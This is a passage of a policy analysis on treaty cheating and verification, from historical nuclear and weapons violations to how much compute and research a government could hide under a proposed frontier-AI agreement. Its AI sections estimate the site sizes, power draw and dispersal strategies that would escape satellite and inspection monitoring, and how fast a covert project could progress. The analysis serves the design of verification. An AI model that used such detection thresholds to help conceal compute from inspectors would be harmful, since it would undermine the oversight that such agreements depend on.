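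If China did carry out the test, it may have learned something useful. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, tests below 100 tons help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and tests of 100 to 1,000 tons can help improve implosion designs. China has acknowledged only 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it has more to learn from each new test. But it already had a working arsenal, and one small test would hardly have changed the nuclear balance.

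The American response could matter more than the alleged test. In October 2025 Trump had ordered the resumption of nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and an internal planning document from February 2026 sets a goal of carrying out his order before the end of 2028. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that an American test would probably set off tests by others. Renewed testing would help China most if China has the most to learn from it.

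Some US actions also suggest a more careful approach. In September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026). It has also held quiet talks with China about the suspected testing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported in October that Washington wanted each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. Similar visits helped settle the argument over Soviet test yields in 1988. The CTBT provides for short-notice inspections, but no country can demand one until the treaty enters into force.

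### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, saying it would respect the limits but stop exchanging data. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and announced countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

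Russia's refusal of inspections was an open violation that also made hidden violations harder to rule out. In January 2025 the State Department said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. That charge is also unproven, and a small excess would have had little military significance.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for another year. Trump called it a "good idea", but the United States had not formally replied by 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired (Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, but an American official said later in February that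 he knew of no such agreement (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

Talks on a replacement had still not begun by late September (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

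## What comparisons across cases show

This table compares the main violations. "Years hidden" is a rough detection time.

| Case | Years hidden | How it came to light | Usable gain | Cost to the cheater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's rearmament in the 1920s | about 4 | Inspectors, informers, the press | A few years' head start in training and design | Almost none |
| Japan's overweight cruisers | Not proven in peacetime | Design figures too good to be true | Slightly stronger cruisers | Years of repairs |
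| Soviet biological weapons | 14 | A defector | None in peacetime | Little beyond the programme's own cost |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 2 to 2½ | Satellite photographs | None | Radar demolished, START delayed |
| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 | 9½ | A lost war, a fleeing engineer, inspectors | None | Programme destroyed, sanctions |
| North Korea's hidden plutonium | 3 | Inspectors' samples | Enough for two bombs at most | The crisis of 1994 |
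| North Korea's uranium | 4 | Intelligence on its purchases | Eventually, most of its bomb material | Lost oil and reactors, sanctions |
| Libya's centrifuges | about 6 | Intelligence, secret talks | None | Programme given up |
| Syria's reactor | about 6 | Photographs Israel obtained | None | Reactor bombed |
| Syria's undeclared chemical weapons | up to 4 | Their use in 2017 | Weapons for a civil war | Missile strike on one air base |
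| Iran's centrifuge work | about 18 | Exiles, then inspectors | Enrichment skills, something to bargain with | Sanctions, sabotage, two wars |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | about 5 | American intelligence on flight tests | A type of missile the United States lacked | End of the treaty, a new American missile |

In the 11 dated cases, cheating stayed hidden for a median of about five years. The Soviet, Iraqi and Iranian programmes stayed hidden longest, and in all three the crucial information came from people who had left the country. In four cases the secret work never produced anything usable. The consequences for cheaters follow no clear pattern. Germany faced almost none for violations that helped it rearm, while Iran faced severe ones and never built a bomb.

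### Why deterrence failed in four cases

Koch and colleagues asked the same 12 questions about Germany, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea, including what the violator hoped to gain and whether it had accepted the agreement freely. Deterrence failed in all four cases, and they think the most important reason may be how much each side cared about the outcome. Germany, Iraq and North Korea generally wanted their weapons more than other governments wanted to stop them. The threat of military action worked better than anything else on such states, although the 1998 air strikes made Iraq less cooperative.

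Their other findings have less support. They conclude that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat, but Weimar Germany cheated as a democracy, and they concede that respect for law matters more than democracy. They also find that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept. Germany and Iraq fit that pattern, but the Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty, which it had joined willingly, and Japan violated naval limits it had helped negotiate. To test either claim, one would also need to look at dictatorships and defeated countries that complied.

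The study also argues that agreements between two countries are easier to enforce than those with many members. Its only example was the radar, but the INF Treaty soon provided another case. The United States pressed Russia about the 9M729 for almost six years, about as long as it had pressed Moscow about the radar, but Russia kept the missile. American persistence may therefore have mattered less in the 1980s than Gorbachev's wish for better relations.

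Their most practical advice is to decide how to respond to likely violations before signing an agreement. They propose reviving an idea from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered a permanent "Red Team" to work out how the Soviet Union might cheat.

### Did Moscow gain from cheating?

Hafemeister worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1990 to 1992. Jesse Helms, the committee's senior Republican, believed that the Soviets would cheat on a massive scale. When the Senate approved START, it required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. The resulting report of March 1993 had four pages on violations of the INF Treaty and about a fifth of a page on the comparison for that treaty, so Hafemeister made his own.

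The president's report listed six INF violations. For example, Soviet crews briefly parked missiles outside two elimination sites, and Soviet officials refused for ten days in 1990 to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister attributes the violations mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and finds none of them militarily significant. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, more than three times the 856 warheads the United States removed.

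The report also listed a more serious probable violation. The Soviet Union had given 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect, and had not declared them. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's missiles. The 72 missiles equal about 4 per cent of the number the Soviet Union destroyed, so they hardly change the balance.

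Hafemeister also judges that the Krasnoyarsk radar had no military significance. His comparison is convincing for the INF Treaty, but it leaves out the largest Soviet violation, which involved biological weapons.

*Russia Cheats* (Schneider, 2016) reaches the opposite conclusion. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, works at the institute that published the study by Koch and colleagues. He argues that Moscow has cheated as a deliberate policy since the 1970s, and that cheating has given it more and better weapons, sometimes at lower cost. Some members of Congress agreed. Mac Thornberry, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said Russia's new intermediate-range weapons were meant to enable Vladimir Putin's "expansionist policies".

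| Schneider's example | Gain he sees | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | More powerful and reliable warheads | The United States dropped the charge in 1990 |
| SS-25 missile, 1980s | A mobile missile still deployed in 2016 | Good evidence, though the Senate never approved SALT II |
| 28 more SS-18 missiles than START allowed, 1990s | Up to 280 extra warheads | Visible in Russia's own declarations, and small beside arsenals of thousands |
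| 9M729 missile | A threat to Europe | A real violation, but Russia could already hit the same targets |
| Suspended inspections of conventional forces, 2007 | Reportedly hid preparations for the 2008 war with Georgia | Possibly useful in a war, but Russia suspended them openly |

Schneider is more persuasive about battlefield nuclear weapons. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow promised to give up nuclear artillery shells, land mines and short-range missiles. An American official said in 2004 that Russia had not entirely kept its promises, while Schneider says the United States fully kept its own. These were political pledges without inspections, but Russia ended up with weapons that the United States had given up. Other charges are much weaker. His claim that Russian air defence missiles can also be used for nuclear strikes on ground targets, for example, comes mainly from one Russian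 journalist.

Moscow therefore gained weapons by cheating, but there is little evidence in the record that those weapons changed the outcome of a crisis or a war. Georgia comes closest. Schneider's point about incentives is stronger. He says that by 2016 the United States had made no substantive response to Moscow's violations apart from Reagan's decision to drop the SALT limits in 1986.

### How often hidden nuclear programmes succeed

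*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017) describes four ways to pursue a bomb: sprinting for it openly, hiding the work, working under a powerful country's protection, and hedging by stopping short. By Narang's later count, 19 states have tried to build nuclear weapons and ten have succeeded (MIT News). Ten of the 19 tried in secret, and only South Africa succeeded, according to *Seeking The Bomb* (Switzer 2024), a review of Narang's book of that name. The nine states that did not try in secret all got the bomb.

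Seven states have pursued nuclear weapons while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and none had a bomb while still a member. South Africa built its weapons in the 1980s, before it joined, so building them did not violate the treaty.

Narang argues that hiding a programme makes it less efficient and gives others time to find it (IndraStra, *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats*, 2017). Iraq's calutrons are an example. But secrecy may not be the main reason hidden programmes fail. States hide their programmes because stronger countries want to stop them, and those countries would try to stop an open programme too.

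The success rate of hiders also depends on how one classifies the states. Narang puts North Korea among the protected states because China sheltered it, although North Korea hid its uranium work. He calls India a sprinter, but RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, groups India with Iraq and South Africa as states that ran long deception campaigns. American officials first learned of India's nuclear test in May 1998 from CNN. If North Korea and India count as hiders, three of 12 hiders succeeded, which raises the success rate from 10 to 25 per cent.

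Failure has not always deterred others from trying. Narang told MIT News that leaders often calculate that "they'll lose the program but not the regime". Syria's Assad stayed in power for 17 years after Israel bombed his reactor.

### How intelligence agencies get it wrong

Governments have misjudged nuclear programmes since the first years of the atomic age. After the Second World War, American agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953, and the head of the American bomb project predicted it would take 20 years (War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*). The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The historian Vince Houghton, whose book Jackson discusses in *Book Review Roundtable*, blames the lack of a centralised intelligence effort like the one against Nazi Germany.

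Alex Bollfrass, then at Harvard, compared American, British and German estimates of nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time. That is weak evidence that they could detect a bomb programme, because most countries are not building a bomb. If five countries in 100 were, an agency that always answered "no" would be right 95 per cent of the time and miss every programme.

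He found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, so the exaggerations about Iraq in 2003 were a major exception. Agencies did worse on large, complex programmes and, surprisingly, on those that imported a lot. They did better where international inspections were stricter, even if inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites.

Agencies have also overestimated weapons programmes. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American failures, finds that the United States overestimated the progress of some nuclear programmes and underestimated others. According to an essay published by the CIA, the agency's analysts of Soviet forces sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case. They feared that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. Under an arms control agreement,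 underestimates delay the detection of cheating and overestimates lead to false accusations.

### Which technologies states can agree to limit

Some weapons are much easier to limit by agreement than others. Vaynman and Volpe explain this in *Dual Use Deception* with two variables. The first is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, which depends on how it looks, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, other states need to look more closely to catch a cheater. The second variable is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, inspectors checking one thing can learn secrets about many others.

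They applied both variables to 24 military technologies. A few changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few other uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many other uses** | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with limited inspections or none | Space weapons since 1970, cyber weapons: no agreement. Biological weapons since 1953: a ban without inspections |

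Long-range missiles show how a technology can move from one category to another. A proposed freeze failed in 1964 partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles, and Moscow refused the inspections needed to tell them apart. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had become visibly different. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

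By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled doubts about such spacecraft, but in 1984 the Reagan administration argued that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

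The theory explains well why Iraq and Iran had to accept nuclear inspectors while the Soviet biological programme faced none. It is less useful for violations that involve only military equipment. Observers could easily distinguish a Japanese cruiser from a merchant ship, but they could not see how much it weighed. Russia disguised the 9M729 as a permitted missile, not as a civilian product.

Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong evidence for their theory because no agreement limits them, but they record no attempt to negotiate one, so this evidence is also weaker than it looks. They expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to control, for both reasons.

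### What the record leaves out

The most successful violations may still be secret. Most of the world learned of South Africa's nuclear bombs only in 1993, when its government announced that it had built and dismantled them. Without that announcement, the count of hidden nuclear programmes might include no successes.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that the strongest verification systems for nuclear agreements have had no known major failures. But they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. A system that catches three attempts out of three could still have a true miss rate as high as 63 per cent, because a system with that rate would catch all three about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The count also leaves out any attempt that nobody noticed. Under one of these systems, the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe went unnoticed until East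 Germany disclosed its share.

Good compliance can also mean that an agreement requires little. The 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia on strategic warheads had no verification of its own, and its limits applied for a single day. American intelligence expected Russia to comply anyway, because its arsenal was expensive to maintain. Governments are often unwilling to sign limits that would constrain them. Bollfrass found that analysts treated the restrictions a government refused as clues to the weapons it wanted to keep as options.

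Agreements that states keep attract little research. Koch and colleagues, who studied only cases of cheating, reply that agreements nobody ever violated are "rare indeed". How rare they are depends on what counts as a violation, because any treaty as complicated as the INF Treaty will produce some minor breaches, such as misplaced missiles. More than 180 states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and seven of them, about 4 per cent, are known to have pursued them while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But this figure makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because most members never wanted a bomb.

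Opened archives help show how much cheating went undiscovered, but they cover some programmes better than others. Historians have worked in German records for decades, and the rearmament of the 1920s is probably the best documented case. The Iraqi and Soviet records reveal much more about Iraq's nuclear programme and the Krasnoyarsk radar than about either country's biological weapons. In all three countries, the archives have mostly added detail to violations that outsiders had already found or suspected, which makes a huge undiscovered programme there less likely.

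But these archives opened because the governments that kept them had fallen. North Korea's government is still in power, and its archives are closed. Historians can therefore study failed cheaters much more thoroughly than the one that got the bomb.

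## How much AI development could be hidden from an agreement

No international agreement limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, is in force in December 2026. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these steps restricts what either country may develop, so all estimates of how much a cheater could hide concern agreements that have only been proposed.

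### What the proposals would limit

AI progress depends on algorithms, data and compute, meaning the chips used to train and run AI models and the processing those chips do. Most proposals for an agreement focus on compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four cap the number of calculations in a single training run, at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

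The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), proposes the lowest ceiling. Its draft treaty would also ban some research and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a looser plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains that the United States and China would move almost all AI chips into data centres that both could audit, then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities.

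A low ceiling is safer, but a cheater needs fewer chips to break it. This table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of the proposed ceilings. Site sizes are in H100-equivalents, a unit that allows for differences between chips. The times assume that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum.

| Size of hidden site (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁷ calculations |
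|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

Inspectors would therefore have to find sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer to enforce MIRI's ceiling. At the highest ceiling, they could safely miss quite a few sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### Why chips are the main thing to watch

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production.

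China's own chip industry is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That is still enough to supply a covert AI project (AI development that a government hides from the other parties to an agreement), so Chinese chip factories would need inspectors too.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, public sources link 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, with no named owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Many of these could probably be traced with better records, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal where it is now. A public search for the largest data centres has located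 only 15 per cent of the chips.

### How small a site has to be

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same cooling equipment as many ordinary commercial buildings, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

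Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use that much power.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other countries could detect most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think hiding sites near the upper end of that range would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

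The limit on the size of a hidden site is a limit on electricity, so the amount of computing it allows will grow as chips become more efficient. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents and look the same from above.

### Estimates of the total

Plan A has the most detailed estimate of how much compute China could hide. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that China is competent at hiding them and the United States at looking for them. It gives an 80 per cent chance that China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. In its scenario the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by early 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

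A member of MIRI's governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Applying the Plan A estimate's percentages to the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count gives a similar range, about 20,000 to 280,000. This similarity is only weak support for either estimate, because both groups want governments to limit AI, both estimates depend heavily on judgement, and no government has tried such a search.

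A cheater would also have to decide how many sites to spread its chips across. Suppose a government hides 280,000 H100-equivalents in 28 sites of 10,000, and each site independently has a 5 per cent chance of discovery each year. Other countries would then have a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one site within a year (1 − 0.95²⁸). Fewer, larger sites would need fewer people to keep the secret, but satellites could spot them more easily.

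### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been evading the restrictions. This smuggling is the best real-world evidence of how well governments can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

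The researchers made this estimate in two ways. First, they added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, for a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of its products to a front company. The researchers lowered the total to allow for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by each dealer's likely sales, which gave 700,000.

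The assumed detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate, because it comes from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud and could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. But other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026) reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through universities and South-East Asian ports.

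As a share of the world's compute, the central smuggling estimate is more than twice the top of the Plan A range. An agreement should do better than the export controls, because both governments would have promised to help. Under the export controls, selling smuggled chips is legal in China, and the United States had no system for following each chip to its final location. Smuggled chips would also not necessarily stay hidden, since a Chinese company that uses them for ordinary business could declare them when an agreement began. Still, the Plan A estimate assumes competent American enforcement, and the record since 2022 is a good reason to doubt that. China would also enter an agreement holding hundreds of thousands of chips that do not appear in any seller's records as Chinese.

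### Research is harder to watch

Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, and the experiments that produce them are often small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's analysis of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of those techniques with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher, who works at MIRI, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

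However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and some of the most important techniques bring most of their benefit only in large training runs. A secret laboratory with a few chips could come up with ideas but would struggle to tell which ones were worth using. MIRI's draft would make it harder to borrow declared chips to test them at scale, because inspectors would check the code of larger training runs against a list of approved methods.

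Governments could also watch the researchers. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and lists 28 ways to check what they are doing or make secret work less likely, including interviews, auditors inside AI companies, software that reviews code, and rewards for whistleblowers. Some of these methods have good precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

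Those regulators work in their own country, with its government behind them. A scientist who exposed a secret state laboratory would risk much more, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. People who had left their country exposed several past programmes, so offering asylum may be more useful than any of the technical methods. Scher also informally estimates that a legal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That is plausible for companies and universities, but a government would not prosecute the people running its own covert project.

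AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, and they could make covert work harder to detect. A government can copy them in secret, and a project that uses them in place of some staff has fewer people who might reveal it. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but inspectors could monitor the systems only where they knew they were running.

Supporters of limits disagree about how much to rely on controlling research. One critic, replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that governments can control chips and factories far better than algorithms, and proposed dismantling the chip industry. He estimated that spies would then have an over 70 per cent chance of uncovering a covert project. The chance would be lower under Plan A, where a secret project could blend in with a huge legal AI industry. Another critic argued that limits on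 data centres would achieve little if researchers could still publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware.

### Comparison with earlier weapons

A covert AI site would be smaller than most of the secret programmes that other countries eventually found, and it would have better cover.

| | What there was to find | Civilian cover | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A building 86 metres high | A claim that it tracked objects in space | 2 to 2½ |
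| Iraq's nuclear programme | Large plants, 27,000 staff | A declared research centre, for part of the work | 9½ |
| Soviet biological weapons | More than 50 institutes and plants | A real drug and animal-feed industry | 14 |
| AI site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | A building of about 2,000 square metres drawing 10 megawatts | Thousands of ordinary data centres | Unknown |

The closest match to a covert AI project is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which also looked like a legal industry. But Soviet scientists could grow more germs whenever they wanted, while a covert AI project could not easily replace its chips once inspectors were watching the chip factories. Chips wear out, perhaps after about five years of heavy use, though nobody has published a good estimate. If that is right, they would last about as long as the typical past violation stayed hidden.

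The hidden compute would be no larger a share of the total than Japan's excess cruiser tonnage (about 3 per cent) or the undeclared SS-23 missiles (about 4 per cent), which hardly mattered. This is reassuring only if so small a share of hidden compute would be equally harmless, which depends on how fast a covert project could progress.

Past treaties also show what kinds of inspection governments have accepted. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, used an Uppsala University database to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used an international body's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, and such inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and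 seals. All ten clauses that protected national technical means from interference were in two-country treaties.

An agreement between the United States and China could therefore follow the Cold War pattern, with each side sending its own inspectors and promising not to obstruct the other's satellites. For a wider treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation that would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and automatically send inspectors when readings looked unusual. They want inspections to be automatic because governments have tended not to demand them when the suspect has a powerful protector. Their data describe what treaties provided for and don't measure what inspectors caught.

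They also point out where the comparison with AI fails. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge what a system could do, not just whether it was there. International weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes so quickly that inspectors would need new procedures every 6 to 24 months.

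Rapid change is the most serious of these problems, because it means inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁷ calculations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could then train it in about five weeks instead of eight years. Governments could lower the ceiling to keep up, but they would soon be looking for sites too small for satellites to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

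## Whether secret AI progress would pay more than secret weapons did

A secret AI system, unlike a secret bomb, might help its owner build the next one, because AI can do AI research and each improvement could speed up the one after it. If so, a covert AI project could start with a tiny share of the world's chips and still become far more valuable than Japan's heavy cruisers or the Soviet Union's stocks of anthrax.

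Secret AI would also be easier to use. The Soviet Union could not intimidate governments with biological weapons they did not know about, but a state could use a hidden AI system to break into computer networks, plan military operations or design other weapons without revealing the system. The United States kept improving its other forces while the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons. Under an agreement to pause AI, however, the honest parties would all stop at the same level, and even a slow secret project could eventually pass them.

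The main reply is that a covert project would have too few chips to get far.

### What a small share of compute can do

Suppose a government hides 500,000 H100-equivalents while other countries openly use 100 million for research, about half of the world's total in early 2029 in the Plan A scenario. The hidden project then has 1/200 as much compute as the open research.

Its research would not be 200 times slower, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, lets the pace of research rise with the square root of compute. On that assumption,

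relative pace = √(500,000 / 100,000,000) ≈ 1/14

In a year, the hidden project would make as much progress as open research makes in 26 days.

The square-root rule may overstate how fast a cheater would progress. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) about five times as fast. By that estimate, the hidden project would run at about 1/41 of the open pace.

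This table uses the square root and shows what happens under other conditions. A pace of 1 is the normal speed of open research.

| Condition | Hidden pace | Open pace |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden project relies on its own research | 0.07 | 1 |
| Half of all open advances leak to it | 0.57 | 1 |
| AI speeds up its research tenfold, but nobody else's | 0.71 | 1 |
| AI speeds up everyone's research tenfold | 0.71 | 10 |
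| Rivals pause | 0.07 | 0 |
| Rivals pause, and AI speeds up hidden research tenfold | 0.71 | 0 |

The hidden project can get ahead of its rivals only if they pause. Leaked algorithms can bring it close to the open labs but not past them, because once it has caught up it has nobody left to copy. Using AI to speed up research does not help it catch up if the open labs have the same AI and 200 times the chips. If its rivals paused, the project would need 14 years to build a lead equal to one year of normal progress, or 17 months if AI made its research ten times as fast from the start.

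A speed-up that large would probably arrive gradually. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as fast, for the same compute, over the stretch from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts in every field. If the hidden project's pace rose smoothly by the same factor while it built its one-year lead, the time needed would be

14.1 × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 5.5 years

The first half of the distance would take more than four of those years, and the last fifth about four months. Compounding therefore helps a small project less than one might expect, but makes the project's progress misleading. An intelligence agency that found it in year four might reasonably judge it far behind, yet have little time left to act.

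### How long a covert project would need

The AI Futures Project's own estimate is longer. According to *Introducing Plan A*, its forecasters calculated that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors estimated that the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The commenter gave it about a 10 per cent chance of reaching AI better than top experts by 2040 without detection, and put the chance that the agreement itself would collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50 per cent.

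A rough calculation supports the estimate of more than a decade. Plan A's agreement starts one year before AI can automate coding, and getting from there to AI that beats top experts takes another 18 months at full speed. The covert project therefore has 30 months of full-speed progress to make. With a thirtieth of the compute, it moves at 1/√30 of full speed, or about 1/5.5, so it needs about 14 years. It would need much less time if the agreement started later.

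| When the agreement starts | Distance left, at full speed | Time for a project with 1/30 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| A year before AI automates coding | 30 months | about 14 years |
| When AI automates coding | 18 months | about 8 years |
| Halfway from there to AI that beats top experts | 3 months | about 16 months |

The last distance is so short because progress in Gan's model speeds up sharply towards the end. The AI Futures Project is aware of the problem. In a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's authors calls covert projects "much more worrying" if an agreement begins deep into an intelligence explosion. The post also says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

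A discovery that made compute less important would shorten all these times. A reader of the same post argued that a human brain needs only about a million billion calculations a second, so 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match the processing of at least 1.5 million brains. But a developer could have enough chips to run such a system without knowing how to build it. The plan's defenders add that researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the discovery is hard to make.

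If someone found a very efficient method, the agreement would be at risk even without spies or smugglers. A participant in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that American and Chinese inspectors working in each other's laboratories would both learn of the method. Each government could then secretly run the system on a few chips, and the agreement would survive only if both were too afraid of the technology to try.

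Another reader, on the AI Futures Project's blog, argued that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. But China would get the same benefit by complying. Cheating would add only a small chance of victory and put the agreement at risk.

### A pause that becomes harder to police

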